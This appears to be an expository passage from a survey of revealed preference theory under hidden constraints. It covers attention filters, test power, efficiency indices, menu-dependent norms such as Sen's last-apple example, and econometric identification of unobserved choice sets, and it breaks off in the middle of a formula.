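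Gaps in the data matter less when they are confined to particular weeks. For example, consumer surveys often record a price only when the consumer buys the good. Crawford and De Rock note that the rest of the record often limits what the missing prices could have been, so an incomplete record can still fail the test.

### Goods the shopper overlooks

A shopper may also leave the cheese behind because she never looks at the cheese shelf. Demuynck and Seel (2018), in *Revealed Preference with Limited Consideration*, work out exactly which purchase records fit a shopper who considers only some of the goods on sale. In economics, a person's *consideration set* is the set of goods or options she considers. It plays the same part as the admissible set, except that inattention, rather than a rule, removes the other options.

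If the observer knows nothing else about which goods she considered, he can be sure only that she considered those she bought. Her choice in a given week then reveals a preference over another affordable basket only if that basket contains no goods besides those she bought that week. This doesn't help explain the choices of the shopper with the bread and milk, who bought both goods in both weeks and so must have considered both. If she had bought only bread in week 1, her choice that week would not have revealed a preference over any basket containing milk.

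Demuynck and Seel show that the same conditions describe a shopper who uses subjective prices, which may differ from the real ones, to decide what to consider. The basic test therefore can't distinguish a shopper who never looks at the cheese from one who wrongly assumes it is too expensive. Demuynck and Seel obtain stricter tests by restricting the subjective prices.

To compare the tests, Demuynck and Seel used ACNielsen Homescan data on purchases by households in the Denver area between January 1993 and March 1995. Grocery data are demanding for this approach because most households don't buy most goods in any one week, and a household may have overlooked any good it didn't buy.

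### When an unchosen option changes the choice

Budgets and prices don't help with the guest who took tea when offered tea, coffee or juice, but coffee when offered only tea or coffee. Masatlioglu and colleagues designed their model of attention for choices like hers. Let $\Gamma(S)$ be the options she notices on menu $S$. The model's condition, that removing an overlooked option doesn't change what else she notices, makes $\Gamma$ an *attention filter*:

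$$\Gamma(S) = \Gamma(S \setminus \{x\}) \quad \text{whenever } x \notin \Gamma(S).$$

Many ordinary habits satisfy this condition, such as reading only the first page of search results or comparing only the three cheapest suppliers. So does deliberately deciding which options are worth examining.

Suppose that the guest makes two more choices, which complete the record for three drinks:

| Offered | She takes |
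|---|---|
| tea, coffee, juice | tea |
| tea, juice | tea |
| juice, coffee | juice |
| tea, coffee | coffee |

Her choices from the pairs form a cycle, so no ranking of the drinks explains them if she always notices every drink. But she switched from tea to coffee when the juice was removed from the full menu. So she must have noticed the juice when it was there, and since she still chose tea, she prefers tea to juice.

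We still can't tell how she ranks coffee. Masatlioglu and colleagues give the first two explanations below for a record of this form, and a third also fits.

| Her ranking, best first | What she overlooks |
|---|---|
| coffee, tea, juice | coffee, whenever juice is on offer |
| tea, juice, coffee | tea, when the only other drink is coffee |
| tea, coffee, juice | tea, when the only other drink is coffee; coffee, when the only other drink is juice |

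All three explanations rank tea above juice and have her noticing both on the full menu. They differ on whether she noticed the coffee there and how much she likes it. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, given choices from every menu, their rule extracts all the information about preference that the model allows. If applying the rule wherever possible and chaining the results doesn't rank two options, some explanation ranks them one way and another the opposite way.

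The same reasoning can reveal inattention. The observer now knows she prefers tea to juice, so if she ever takes juice from a larger menu that also includes tea, he can infer that she overlooked the tea.

These inferences can overturn what the choices seem to show. Masatlioglu and colleagues imagine a supermarket with two aisles and a customer who visits only the first aisle, which holds two products. Products $x$ and $y$ come in boxes too big to share an aisle, and the shop gives $y$ priority for the first aisle, so she never buys $x$ when $y$ is in stock. An observer who assumed she saw every product in stock would conclude that she likes $y$ better.

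When all four products are in stock, the first aisle holds $y$ and $z$, and she buys $z$. When $y$ sells out, $x$ takes its place and she buys $x$. When $z$ sells out too, the fourth product, $t$, moves forward and she buys $t$. The first change in her choice shows that she prefers $z$ to $y$, and the second that she prefers $x$ to $z$. She therefore prefers $x$ to $y$, although she has never chosen $x$ over $y$.

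The shop's layout is effectively a hidden constraint, and the same inferences hold for any rule that meets the attention filter's condition.

The model can fail to fit a set of choices, but only when there are at least four options. Suppose a guest offered tea, juice, coffee or water takes tea, but takes coffee when the juice is removed. Under the model, she must prefer tea to juice. Suppose she also takes juice when offered tea, juice or coffee, but takes coffee when the tea is removed. Then she must prefer juice to tea, and no ranking combined with an attention filter can fit both results. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that a complete record fails only if it contains a contradiction of this sort or a longer cycle.

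An agent whose choices are perfectly consistent presents a different difficulty. Dean (2022) points out in *Bounded Rationality I* that the method provides information about preference only when choices violate the weak axiom. If a guest always takes the highest drink in one fixed order, we can't tell from the model whether she compared every drink on offer or noticed only the one she took.

### Would random choices pass?

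Passing a test is evidence for a theory only if the record of choices could easily have failed it. Statisticians call a test's ability to detect a false theory its *power*. To measure power, the observer needs some idea of how people would behave if the theory were false.

In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed the benchmark that most studies still use, which is how often a shopper who picks a random point on each budget line would violate the axiom. In the example of two weeks of bread and milk, the budget lines cross at 8/3 loaves and 8/3 cartons. A violation requires buying more than 8/3 loaves in week 1 and more than 8/3 cartons in week 2. The shopper can afford at most four loaves in week 1, so a random choice meets the first condition with probability $(4 - 8/3)/4 = 1/3$. The second condition has the same probability, so the chance of a violation is 1/9.

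Eight out of nine random shoppers would therefore pass, so a pass in these two weeks would be very weak evidence that someone has stable preferences, though a failure would be more informative. If the budget lines hadn't crossed, as can happen when someone's income rises and prices hardly move, every pair of purchases would have passed.

Random spending is only one alternative to rational choice, and not a very realistic one. James Andreoni and colleagues suggested drawing the artificial choices from those that real people made. They also proposed calculating how far the budgets would have to change before a passing record would fail. Suppose the shopper had bought two loaves and four cartons in week 1 and four loaves and two cartons in week 2. Each basket costs 8 in the week she buys it and 10 in the other week, so her choices wouldn't conflict until her budgets were about 25% larger.

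Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford (2011) combined fit and power in one number, using a measure of predictive success from the game theorist Reinhard Selten. Crawford and De Rock define it as

$$r - a,$$

where $r$ is the share of observed records that pass and $a$ is the share of all possible behaviour that would pass. The score is 1 if everyone passes a test that almost nothing else would pass, and 0 if everyone passes a test that nothing can fail. For the two weeks of shopping, $a$ is 8/9. If 90% of shoppers passed, that might look like strong support for the theory, but the score would be only about 0.01.

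Inoue, in *On observable restrictions of choice models*, applied Bronars's approach to hidden consideration sets. Each simulated record contained random choices from 20 menus, which held between two and eight of ten possible options. There were 10,000 such records. Inoue tested them against an attention filter and several other restrictions:

- Under a *competition filter*, an option that the agent considers on a large menu is one she also considers on any smaller menu that contains it. A product may go unnoticed on a crowded shelf but stand out on an emptier one.
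- Under a *shortlist*, the agent first discards any option that another option on the menu beats according to a fixed set of comparisons, then picks her favourite from the rest. A rule against using a chipped cup while an intact one is available works this way. The comparisons can't run in a circle, and in the stricter version they must also be transitive.

The last column gives the highest predictive success that each theory could achieve on such data, if every real person passed.

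| What the theory allows | Random records that pass | Highest possible $r - a$ |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, every option considered | none | 1.00 |
| Attention filter | 99.27% | 0.01 |
| Competition filter | 62.98% | 0.37 |
| Filter of both kinds at once | 3.96% | 0.96 |
| Shortlist | 2.59% | 0.97 |
| Transitive shortlist | 0.06% | 1.00 |

With this kind of data, learning that someone's choices fit an attention filter tells us almost nothing. More than 60% of random records satisfy each of the two filter conditions separately, but fewer than 4% satisfy both with a single consideration set for each menu. Two weak assumptions about a hidden constraint can be strong in combination, so an observer with a permissive test may be able to strengthen it by adding something else they know about the constraint.

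These rates depend on which menus are used. Ten options can form 1,013 menus of two or more. Among 20 of these menus picked at random, only about two of the 190 pairs differ by the removal of a single option, which is the most informative comparison about attention. An experimenter who chose the menus carefully could get a more powerful test from the same number of choices.

### Near misses

Real records contain slips, and a strict test treats a trivial slip the same as complete inconsistency. In 1973 Afriat suggested measuring how much money the violations waste. Suppose we count one basket as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost no more than a fraction $e$ of what the consumer spent on the first. The *critical cost efficiency index* is the largest $e$, up to 1, at which the record passes. A record that satisfies the generalized axiom scores 1.

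The bread and milk shopper spent 8 each week when the other basket cost 7, so her Afriat index is 7/8, or 0.875. This means we can explain her choices if we allow her to waste 12.5% of her budget. Federico Echenique and colleagues suggested a related measure, based on how much a trader could gain by exploiting the cycle in her preferences. He could gain 1 each week, or 2 of the 16 she spent in total, which is also 12.5%. The two measures can differ in longer records, because Afriat's depends on the smallest adjustment that removes every violation, while the trader's gain adds up the losses around a cycle.

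Some researchers use scores like these to compare people. Choi, Kariv and colleagues applied a laboratory method for studying the rationality of decisions to a representative panel of more than 2,000 Dutch-speaking households, and had a wide range of social and economic information about the members. Nitsch et al. (2022) caution that the founders of revealed preference theory intended to test a particular set of choices, and that treating consistency as a characteristic of the person goes beyond this.

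Hidden constraints are another reason to interpret the score cautiously. If the shop rationed milk in week 1, the shopper's score of 0.875 reflects the observer's ignorance of the ration, and she may have wasted nothing.

Tolerating some waste also reduces the test's power. If we accept any index of at least 0.875, her record just passes, and the share of random shoppers who fail falls from 1/9 to 1/16. An observer who wants to excuse small mistakes should therefore recalculate the random benchmark with the same tolerance.

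### Records with only a few menus

The theorem about attention filters assumes that the observer has seen a choice from every menu. He almost never has. A natural shortcut is to look for a ranking and an attention filter that work on the menus he did see. de Clippel and Rozen (2021), in *Bounded rationality and limited data sets*, show that this can pass a record which no agent of the assumed kind could have produced. Here is their example, with one option relabelled:

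| Menu | $a, e$ | $c, e$ | $a, b, d$ | $a, d, e$ | $b, d, e$ | $b, c, e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | $e$ | $c$ | $d$ | $a$ | $b$ | $e$ |

These six choices pass the shortcut test. The problem appears when we ask what the agent would choose from $\{b, d\}$, a menu the observer never saw.

1. Removing $d$ from $\{a, d, e\}$ changes her choice from $a$ to $e$. She must have noticed $d$, so she prefers $a$ to $d$.
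2. Removing $b$ from $\{b, c, e\}$ changes her choice from $e$ to $c$, so by the same reasoning she prefers $e$ to $b$.
3. She took $d$ from $\{a, b, d\}$ although she prefers $a$, so she overlooked $a$ there. Removing it changes nothing, and she would take $d$ from $\{b, d\}$.
4. She took $b$ from $\{b, d, e\}$ although she prefers $e$, so she overlooked $e$ there. Removing it changes nothing, and she would take $b$ from $\{b, d\}$.

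She can't do both. The shortcut doesn't detect this conflict because it arises only on the unseen menu. De Clippel and Rozen found that earlier studies had used this shortcut to test limited attention and shortlists. They argue that a record is consistent with a theory only if the theory permits some set of choices, covering every possible menu, that agrees with the record.

The standard theory of rational choice doesn't have this problem. Once the observer finds a ranking that explains the choices he saw, he can apply it to any new menu. With a hidden constraint, he also has to extend the constraint to the new menu, and sometimes no extension exists. An observer who studies past choices to predict new ones may therefore accept a theory that yields no prediction for the next menu.

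De Clippel and Rozen also provide a correct test for attention filters, which Inoue restates. The test applies to each pair of menus from which the agent chose differently even though both choices were on both menus. For each pair, either she prefers her choice from the first menu to something that was only on the first, or she prefers her choice from the second menu to something that was only on the second. The record passes if a single ranking satisfies all of these conditions.

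De Clippel and Rozen prove that finding such a ranking is NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, no method is fast on every record. The problem becomes easy if, for every two menus that conflict in this way, the record also includes the menu of options they share. In the example, the record would also need her choices from $\{a, d\}$, $\{b, d\}$ and $\{b, e\}$.

### The price of a flexible constraint

The more freedom the observer gives the hidden constraint, the weaker the test becomes, because a failing record has more ways to pass. With enough freedom, it can be impossible for any record to fail. In the two weeks of bread and milk, random shoppers fail one time in nine if the budget is the only limit. If we also allow for an unseen milk ration in week 1, none of them can fail, because every pair of baskets that fails under the budget alone has more milk in week 2 than in week 1. A ration equal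 to the amount of milk bought in week 1 would explain those choices.

Flexibility about when a constraint applies is the main reason these tests can fail to rule anything out. Dean makes this point about *satisficing*, in which a person looks through the options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. If she always searches in the same order, her choices look exactly like those of someone maximising a fixed preference. If the order can change from menu to menu, satisficing can explain any set of choices.

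A flat ban forbids the same options on every menu. If each menu contains at least one permitted option, allowing for such a ban doesn't weaken the test, because any choices that a ranking and a flat ban can explain together can also be explained by a ranking that puts the banned options at the bottom. The test therefore can't distinguish the ban from a preference. A constraint can produce choices that no fixed ranking explains only if it varies from one menu or occasion to another.

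## Norms that depend on what else is on offer

Rules of politeness often vary with the menu. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, uses one of them to argue that choices which break the weak axiom can be perfectly reasonable. A diner faces the last apple in the fruit basket. She decides to behave decently and takes nothing. Had the basket held two apples, she would have taken one. Write $x$ for taking nothing, $y$ for taking the first apple and $z$ for taking the other one. Then

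$$C(\{x, y\}) = \{x\}, \qquad C(\{x, y, z\}) = \{y\}.$$

These two choices violate the weak axiom, as the guest's choices between tea and coffee do, so no ranking of the three options produces both. Her behaviour still wouldn't seem odd to anyone at the table.

Sen concludes that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without knowing something about their objectives, values or norms. This is a problem for an observer who hopes to infer those values and norms from the choices.

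### When the menu carries information

Sen's second example has the same form as the first. A distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she accepts rather than stay at home. If the acquaintance had offered her a choice of tea or cocaine, she would have stayed at home. Again, adding an option that she doesn't take changes her choice between the other two.

Here the reason is that she learns something from the offer. Sen calls this the *epistemic value* of a menu. Bossert and Suzumura explain the case without any norm by separating what she chooses from what she ends up with. Her ranking of outcomes, best first, is:

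1. tea in a house without cocaine
2. staying at home
3. tea in a house where people take cocaine
4. taking cocaine

When the invitation is only for tea, she doesn't know which kind of house it is, and she may think tea is worth the risk. Once the host offers cocaine, she knows that tea would mean the third outcome, so she prefers to stay at home, even though her ranking of outcomes hasn't changed.

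The apple is different because having another one beside it affects whether she can politely take it, but not how good it is to eat.

An observer who sees only the choices can't make this distinction. A norm against accepting tea from anyone who also offers cocaine, combined with a preference for tea over staying at home and for staying at home over cocaine, produces the same two choices as the explanation about information. To tell the two explanations apart, the observer would have to change what she knows without changing the menu. Suppose a friend tells her about the host's habits beforehand, and the host then offers only tea. She now stays at home if her earlier choices depended on information, but goes if she was following a norm about what the host offers. Bossert and Suzumura set such cases aside in their paper on norms, and deal with norms and the information in menus together in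 *Rationality, External Norms and the Epistemic Value of Menus* (2008).

Describing the options more fully can remove the conflict in Sen's example, but it can also make the weak axiom impossible to violate. If "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options, the diner does not contradict herself, and this is probably close to how she sees it. But if the description of an option may mention everything else on the menu, no option ever appears on two menus, so no two choices can conflict.

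### Rationality relative to a norm

Bossert and Suzumura keep the descriptions of the options unchanged and let the norm depend on the menu. They write a norm as a list of forbidden pairs, and the diner's norm has a single entry, $N = \{(\{x, y\}, y)\}$. Her admissible set $A_N(S)$ is then $\{x\}$ when there is one apple and the whole menu when there are two. As Bossert and Suzumura acknowledge, Sen suggested in 1997 that a person might first narrow the menu to a permissible subset and then look for the best option in it, but he didn't connect this to the theory of rationalizability.

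They call a choice function $C$ *$N$-rationalizable* if there is a relation $R$, read as "at least as good as", such that for every menu $S$ in the record and every option $x$ on it,

$$x \in C(S) \iff x \in A_N(S) \ \text{ and } \ x \, R \, y \ \text{ for every } y \in A_N(S).$$

The agent chooses exactly the admissible options that she likes at least as well as every other admissible option. If $N$ is empty, this is the ordinary theory of rational choice.

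The observer can't see $R$, so he builds a substitute from the record, using the amended principle of revealed preference, which counts only comparisons with admissible options:

$$x \, R_C \, y \iff x \in C(S) \ \text{ and } \ y \in A_N(S) \ \text{ for some menu } S \text{ in the record}.$$

He then adds every comparison that follows from a chain of existing ones, as in the test for shoppers. The result is the *transitive closure* of $R_C$, written $tc(R_C)$.

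Bossert and Suzumura's third theorem says that a transitive $R$ can $N$-rationalize the choices exactly when the following holds for every menu $S$ in the record and every $x \in A_N(S)$:

$$\text{if } x \; tc(R_C) \; y \ \text{ for every } y \in A_N(S), \ \text{ then } x \in C(S).$$

If her choices, chained together, show that $x$ is at least as good as everything else she may take from a menu, then $x$ must be among her choices from that menu.

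The proof has two halves. Suppose first that some transitive $R$ explains the choices. Whenever she chose $x$ while $y$ was admissible, the definition requires $x \, R \, y$. So $R$ contains every direct comparison in $R_C$ and, because it is transitive, every chain of them. If an admissible option is at the top of a menu according to these chains, it is therefore also at the top according to $R$, and she chooses it.

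Now suppose the condition holds. The observer can then use $tc(R_C)$ as the relation $R$. By construction, anything the agent chose from a menu is at the top of the admissible set, and the condition guarantees that the agent chose everything at the top. So $tc(R_C)$ explains the record.

This relation may leave some pairs of options uncompared. A theorem that goes back to Edward Szpilrajn in 1930 lets the observer fill these gaps without reversing any strict preference, so whenever a transitive relation explains the choices, a complete ranking does too. Bossert and Suzumura's other two theorems give the corresponding conditions for agents whose preferences are less orderly. For an agent whose $R$ need not be transitive, the condition uses $R_C$ itself instead of its closure.

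Here is the test applied to the diner, with and without her norm.

| | No norm | Norm forbids $y$ from $\{x, y\}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible on $\{x, y\}$ | $x$, $y$ | $x$ |
| Admissible on $\{x, y, z\}$ | $x$, $y$, $z$ | $x$, $y$, $z$ |
| Revealed by choosing $x$ from $\{x, y\}$ | $x$ at least as good as $y$ | nothing about $y$ |
| Revealed by choosing $y$ from $\{x, y, z\}$ | $y$ at least as good as $x$ and $z$ | $y$ at least as good as $x$ and $z$ |
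| Result | fails, because $y$ should be among her choices from $\{x, y\}$ | passes |

Given the norm, taking nothing from the nearly empty basket doesn't show that she dislikes apples, because that was her only decent option. Her other choice shows that she would rather have an apple than go without.

### A second norm for the same apples

All of this assumes that the observer already knows the norm. Yamamori (2013), in *Norm Based Rationalization and the uniqueness of External Norm*, interprets the same dinner differently. When the basket holds two apples, the diner takes one to avoid embarrassing her host. When it holds only one, she can decline it and appear considerate towards the other guests.

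On this reading, the norm is "do not refuse when there is plenty". It forbids $x$, taking nothing, when the menu is $\{x, y, z\}$, but allows it when the menu is $\{x, y\}$. Suppose she likes $x$ best, then $y$, then $z$. She takes $x$ from the smaller menu and $y$ from the larger one, where $x$ is forbidden. These are the choices Sen described.

The two readings differ on what she wants. In Sen's, she would like an apple, but manners keep her from taking the last one. In Yamamori's, she would rather not have an apple but takes one out of politeness. A considerate host would urge the first diner to have the last apple and would stop offering fruit to the second.

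We can count how many norms fit. A norm can leave three different nonempty admissible sets on $\{x, y\}$ and seven on $\{x, y, z\}$, which makes 21 norms for these two menus. Eight of them permit what she actually took, and six of those eight are compatible with some ranking:

| Admissible on $\{x, y\}$ | Admissible on $\{x, y, z\}$ | What her ranking must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $x$, $y$, $z$ | $y$ above both $x$ and $z$ |
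| $x$ | $x$, $y$ | $y$ above $x$ |
| $x$ | $y$, $z$ | $y$ above $z$ |
| $x$ | $y$ | nothing |
| $x$, $y$ | $y$, $z$ | $x$ above $y$, and $y$ above $z$ |
| $x$, $y$ | $y$ | $x$ above $y$ |

Sen's norm is in the first row and Yamamori's is in the fifth. Two of the six norms imply that she prefers the apple $y$ to nothing, two imply the opposite, and two imply neither.

Knowing her tastes would help the observer narrow down the norm. Suppose he has seen her alone in her own kitchen, where no manners apply, and her tastes are the same at dinner. If he saw her eat the only apple, he can cross out the last two rows, and every remaining norm forbids taking the last apple. If he saw her leave it uneaten, he can cross out the first two rows, and every remaining norm forbids refusing an apple when there are two. Either way, he learns which rule changed her behaviour, but he still can't tell what else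 the norm forbids. If he guessed wrongly about whether she likes apples, he would infer the wrong rule. In inverse constraint learning, the nominal reward represents the agent's tastes.

### When only one norm fits

Bossert and Suzumura's theorems take $N$ as given. They test whether someone's choices make sense given a norm that the observer learned about some other way. If the observer may pick the norm, every choice function passes under the trivial constraint, which Yamamori interprets as the agent having done what she had to do.

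He then asks when the choices fit only one norm. Since the trivial one always fits, it has to be the only one. Yamamori proves that this happens exactly when, for any two options $x$ and $y$ on the same menu, there is a chain of options

$$x = x_0, \; x_1, \; \ldots, \; x_K = y$$

in which she chose each option together with the next one from some menu in the record. Choosing two options together means being content with either.

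For example, suppose a guest will take either fruit when offered an apple or a pear, and either when offered a pear or a plum, but only the apple when offered an apple or a plum. Whatever the norm is, the first two choices show that she likes the three fruits equally, so she would take the plum in the third case too if she were free to. The norm must therefore forbid the plum when the alternative is an apple, and it can't forbid anything else, because she was willing to take every other option in the three offers.

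Without such a chain, a second norm always fits the same choices. Some menu then contains an option she chose and one she didn't, with no chain between them. The observer can start from the trivial norm, permit the unchosen option on that menu, and suppose that she likes it less.

The condition fails whenever the agent chooses a single option every time and at least one menu offers more than one. That is true of nearly any record an observer could collect by watching what people take. The condition holds only if the agent is indifferent between all the options on each menu. So if no norm is ruled out in advance, choices alone can identify the norm only for such an agent.

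If the two apples are identical, the diner should be content with either, so her choice from the larger menu should be recorded as $\{y, z\}$. Recording this indifference cuts the number of norms that fit from six to three, but they still don't settle whether she wants an apple. One implies that she does, one implies that she doesn't, and one leaves the question open.

### Narrower classes of norms

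To make the theory testable, Yamamori suggests limiting the norms, for instance to those based on an ethical ranking of the options. Baigent (2007), in *Choice, norms and revealed preference*, had already recommended studying particular classes of norms, for a somewhat different reason. He considered agents who apply one choice procedure after another, where at least one comes from a norm. However the procedures are arranged, the final choices may or may not look like those of someone maximizing a preference. Knowing only that someone obeys a norm therefore doesn't tell us whether to expect her choices to be consistent.

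The standard example of a narrower class is a rule about cake that Sen describes as learned at one's mother's knee, which is never to take the largest slice. In *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest* (1996), Baigent and Gaertner work out what choices this rule produces. Let $G(S, R)$ be the greatest options on menu $S$ according to a ranking $R$, here the largest slices. Let $G^*(S, R)$ be the same set if it contains a single slice, and the empty set if several slices tie for largest. Then

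$$C(S) = G\big(S \setminus G^*(S, R), \, R\big).$$

If one slice is larger than all the others, the diner puts it out of bounds and takes the largest of the rest. If there is a tie for largest, she can take one of those without seeming greedy. (The formula leaves nothing to take when there is only one slice, so it applies to menus of two or more.)

She takes the small slice when offered a small one and a medium one, but takes the medium one when a large slice is added. This violates the weak axiom as the apple choices do, but the theory now makes definite predictions. Suppose there are four slices of different sizes and we record a single choice from each of the 11 menus with at least two slices. There are 20,736 possible records. If any norm is allowed, the theory permits all of them. Under the cake rule, each ranking of the slices produces exactly one record, so the theory permits only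 24, even if the observer doesn't know the ranking. The ordinary theory of preference also permits 24 records, none of which are permitted under the cake rule.

*Norm-Constrained Choices* (Xu, 2007) shows how to recover the diner's ranking when the observer knows that she follows this rule. The observer reverses her choices from pairs, because the slice she leaves is the one she ranks higher. One of Xu's conditions for testing the rule is that if she takes $x$ over $y$ and $x$ over $z$, she must not take $x$ when all three are on offer. Someone who likes small slices would break this condition by taking the smallest every time.

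Xu also analyses a rule of taking the middle option, which he connects with Confucius's teaching about balance. When the number of slices is even, his rule is to take the smaller of the two middle slices.

| Slices on offer | Likes small slices | Never takes the largest | Takes the middle one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | smaller | smaller | smaller |
| 3 | smallest | second largest | second largest |
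| 4 | smallest | second largest | third largest |

An observer can't tell any of these diners apart by offering two slices of cake. With three slices, the observer can tell whether a diner is acting on taste or manners, but it takes four to tell which kind of manners she has. If the observer assumes that only these three explanations are possible, one well-chosen set of slices is enough to identify the right one.

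In some classes, the norm can be read from behaviour even more directly. Xu discusses an example of Sen's in which someone reads the government's newspaper when several papers are on sale, but refuses to read it once the government has banned the others. He considers two norms of protest. Under the stricter one, a person never takes anything that she would refuse if it were the only option. This doesn't fit the newspaper reader, but the weaker norm does. Under that one, a person refuses everything on a menu if she would refuse each item on its own, and otherwise takes whatever she likes best. In both cases, an observer who knows the class can find out exactly what the norm forbids by offering each item alone and noting what the person refuses.

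### Choosing the class

These results are useful only if the class is well chosen, and Bossert and Suzumura have two objections to Baigent and Gaertner's choice. One is that the informal rule lets the diner choose either slice when two tie for largest, while the formula has her choose both. They conclude that the formal theory doesn't capture the rule it was meant to describe. This seems a fairly minor problem, since we can read $C(S)$ as a list of the slices she would be content to take.

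Their other objection is more serious. Suppose the basket holds one apple and one orange, and the diner prefers apples. Under the formula, she takes the orange. But politeness doesn't require this if the other guests all prefer oranges, because she would be leaving them the fruit they like less. The formula uses a single ranking both for what the diner wants and for what she should leave to be polite. This works for cake because we can assume everyone wants a larger slice. The single ranking is also why Xu can recover her preferences by reversing her choices from pairs.

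A more realistic model would separate the two rankings. If the norm concerns size, the observer can see which slice is largest, so he knows $N$ in advance. Bossert and Suzumura's theorem then applies directly, and her choices among the remaining slices reveal her own tastes, such as whether she likes icing. To do the same with the apple and the orange, he would first have to find out what she believes the other guests want.

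In *Revealed norm obedience*, Tutić (2015) studies a different class of norms, which prescribe what to choose in some situations and let the agent follow her preferences in the rest. He characterizes the choice functions that this procedure can explain. A norm that prescribes one option forbids all the others on that menu, so her choice there reveals nothing about her preferences. The observer therefore needs some idea of which situations the norm covers. If it might cover all of them, the observer cannot rule out the trivial constraint.

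Tamate (2015), in *External Norms and Systematically Observed Norms*, points out that economists have used two criteria to find suitable norms. Sen takes a norm seriously if the behaviour it produces is ethically meaningful, whereas behavioural economists look for systematic patterns in what people do. The ethical criterion rules out the trivial constraint, since nobody would defend a rule against everything that a particular diner happened not to eat. But it doesn't decide between the two norms for the apples, because leaving the last one for someone else and accepting a host's generosity are both good manners.

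## What kinds of variation reveal a hidden choice set

Two opposite norms fit the diner's choices because the observer saw her in only one kind of situation. He could learn more if something changed only her manners or only her appetite. Econometricians have looked for changes like these since the 1970s, because they often don't know which products a shopper noticed or which hospitals would have admitted a patient. They usually have a few choices from each of thousands of people rather than one person's choices from many menus, so they work with the share of people who choose each option.

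### One share and two unknowns

Suppose 40% of the people who walk home from an office go through the park and the other 60% follow the canal. This could be because everyone is allowed to use the park and 40% prefer it, or because a rule keeps half of them out and 80% of the rest prefer it.

Charles Manski wrote down the general relation in 1977. The share of people who choose option $j$ is

$$P(j) = \sum_{A \ni j} P(A)\, P(j \mid A),$$

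where the sum runs over every possible admissible set $A$ that contains $j$. $P(A)$ is the share of people who have that admissible set, and $P(j \mid A)$ is the share of those people who choose $j$ from it. If everyone may use the canal, the park belongs to only one possible set, the one with both routes. The formula then reduces to $0.4 = q \times p$, where $q$ is the share of people who may enter the park and $p$ is the share of those who choose it. One equation can't determine both.

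The share of all the walkers who prefer the park is therefore only partially identified. (Economists call a quantity *point identified* when a single value fits.) Molinari calls the set of all the values that fit, and no others, the *sharp identification region*. Here are the regions under four sets of assumptions:

| What the observer assumes | Share who prefer the park |
|---|---|
| Everyone may use the canal | 40% to 100% |
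| Also, at least 80% may use the park | 40% to 60% |
| Also, the ban is unrelated to taste | 40% to 50% |
| Everyone may use both routes | 40% |

Every row uses the same data. Counting more walkers would make the 40% figure more precise, but only the assumptions narrow the range. Molinari recommends presenting results this way, starting with what the data show alone and adding assumptions step by step. She cites Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl, who warned in 1950 against choosing assumptions because they deliver a unique answer. The assumption in the last row is the most common in applied work and the least plausible here.

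### Modelling the hidden sets or cancelling them out

Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, measured the error caused by assuming that everyone can choose every option. They simulated 1,000 people who each made ten choices from up to five options, and set the weight these people gave to quality at 2. An analyst who assumed that all five options were always available underestimated that weight by 11% when a tenth of the people lacked one option, by 36% when half of them did, and by 57% when 30% of them had only two options. The estimates are too low because someone who takes a worse option when she can't have the best one looks as if she doesn't care much about quality.

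Allowing tastes to differ between people didn't solve the problem. Everyone in the simulation had the same taste for quality, but the more flexible model estimated large differences in taste whenever some people lacked options. So an observer who overlooks constraints may mistake differences in people's options for differences in their tastes.

Crawford and colleagues describe two remedies. The first is *integrating over* the hidden sets, which means modelling both parts of Manski's formula and estimating them together. The analyst learns about both tastes and constraints, and can predict what people would do if the constraints changed. But ten options can form 1,023 admissible sets, and twenty can form more than a million. Analysts therefore tend to assume that each option enters the set independently of the others, as Michelle Goeree did in a 2008 study of more than 2,100 personal computers.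 That may be reasonable for shoppers who happen to notice one advertisement and miss another, but it describes most norms poorly, since a rule against eating pork removes every pork dish from the menu at once.

The other remedy, *differencing out*, removes the hidden sets from the calculation. It is easiest to see in the *logit* model, which gives each option a score $v$ and makes the chance of choosing $j$ from the set $A$

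$$P(j \mid A) = \frac{e^{v_j}}{\sum_{k \in A} e^{v_k}}.$$

Suppose someone walks home on two days and takes the canal once and the road once. Let $c_1$ and $r_1$ be the scores of the canal and the road on day 1, and $c_2$ and $r_2$ their scores on day 2. The chance that she takes the canal first and then the road is

$$\frac{e^{c_1}}{D_1} \times \frac{e^{r_2}}{D_2},$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the sums over her admissible set on each day. These sums depend on whether she may use the park, which the observer doesn't know. But the chance that she takes the two routes in the opposite order has the same denominators, so they cancel when we divide one chance by the other:

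$$\frac{P(\text{canal, then road})}{P(\text{road, then canal})} = e^{(c_1 - r_1) - (c_2 - r_2)}.$$

Suppose the road takes 20 minutes on both days, while the canal takes 14 minutes on day 1, when it is dry, and 20 on day 2, when it is muddy. If each extra minute lowers a route's score by $b$, the ratio is $e^{6b}$. If three times as many people took the canal on the dry day and the road on the muddy day as did the reverse, then $b = \ln 3 / 6$, or about 0.18. The observer has measured how much people dislike a longer walk without knowing who may enter the park.

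He does need to know that both routes were open to her on both days. Crawford and colleagues use the term *sufficient set* for a set of options that the observer can safely assume were all in the true set. This can include everything a person ever chooses if her constraints never change, but only what she has chosen by the time of a given choice if she discovers new options over time. In their simulations, estimates using sufficient sets were off by at most 1.3%.

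Because differencing out cancels the constraint, the observer can use it to learn what people want but not what they are forbidden to do. He could then use those preferences in place of a guessed nominal reward. The method is also limited to data from people who switch between options.

### Responses that full consideration rules out

An observer can learn about the hidden sets themselves by looking for reactions to price that would be impossible if everyone considered every option. In standard models where everyone does, reactions to price are symmetric. If raising the price of plan A by \$1 adds some number of customers to plan B, then raising the price of B by \$1 adds the same number to A. With only two plans, this is because choices depend only on the difference between the prices.

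Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose?*, use departures from this symmetry to estimate which options people considered. Suppose customers keep last year's insurance plan, plan 0, unless it becomes bad enough to make them look at the others. Let $\mu(p_0)$ be the chance that a customer looks, which depends on the price of her current plan. If $s_j^*$ is the share that plan $j$ would have if everyone looked, the shares that the observer sees are

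$$s_j = \mu(p_0)\, s_j^*, \qquad s_0 = 1 - \mu(p_0) + \mu(p_0)\, s_0^*.$$

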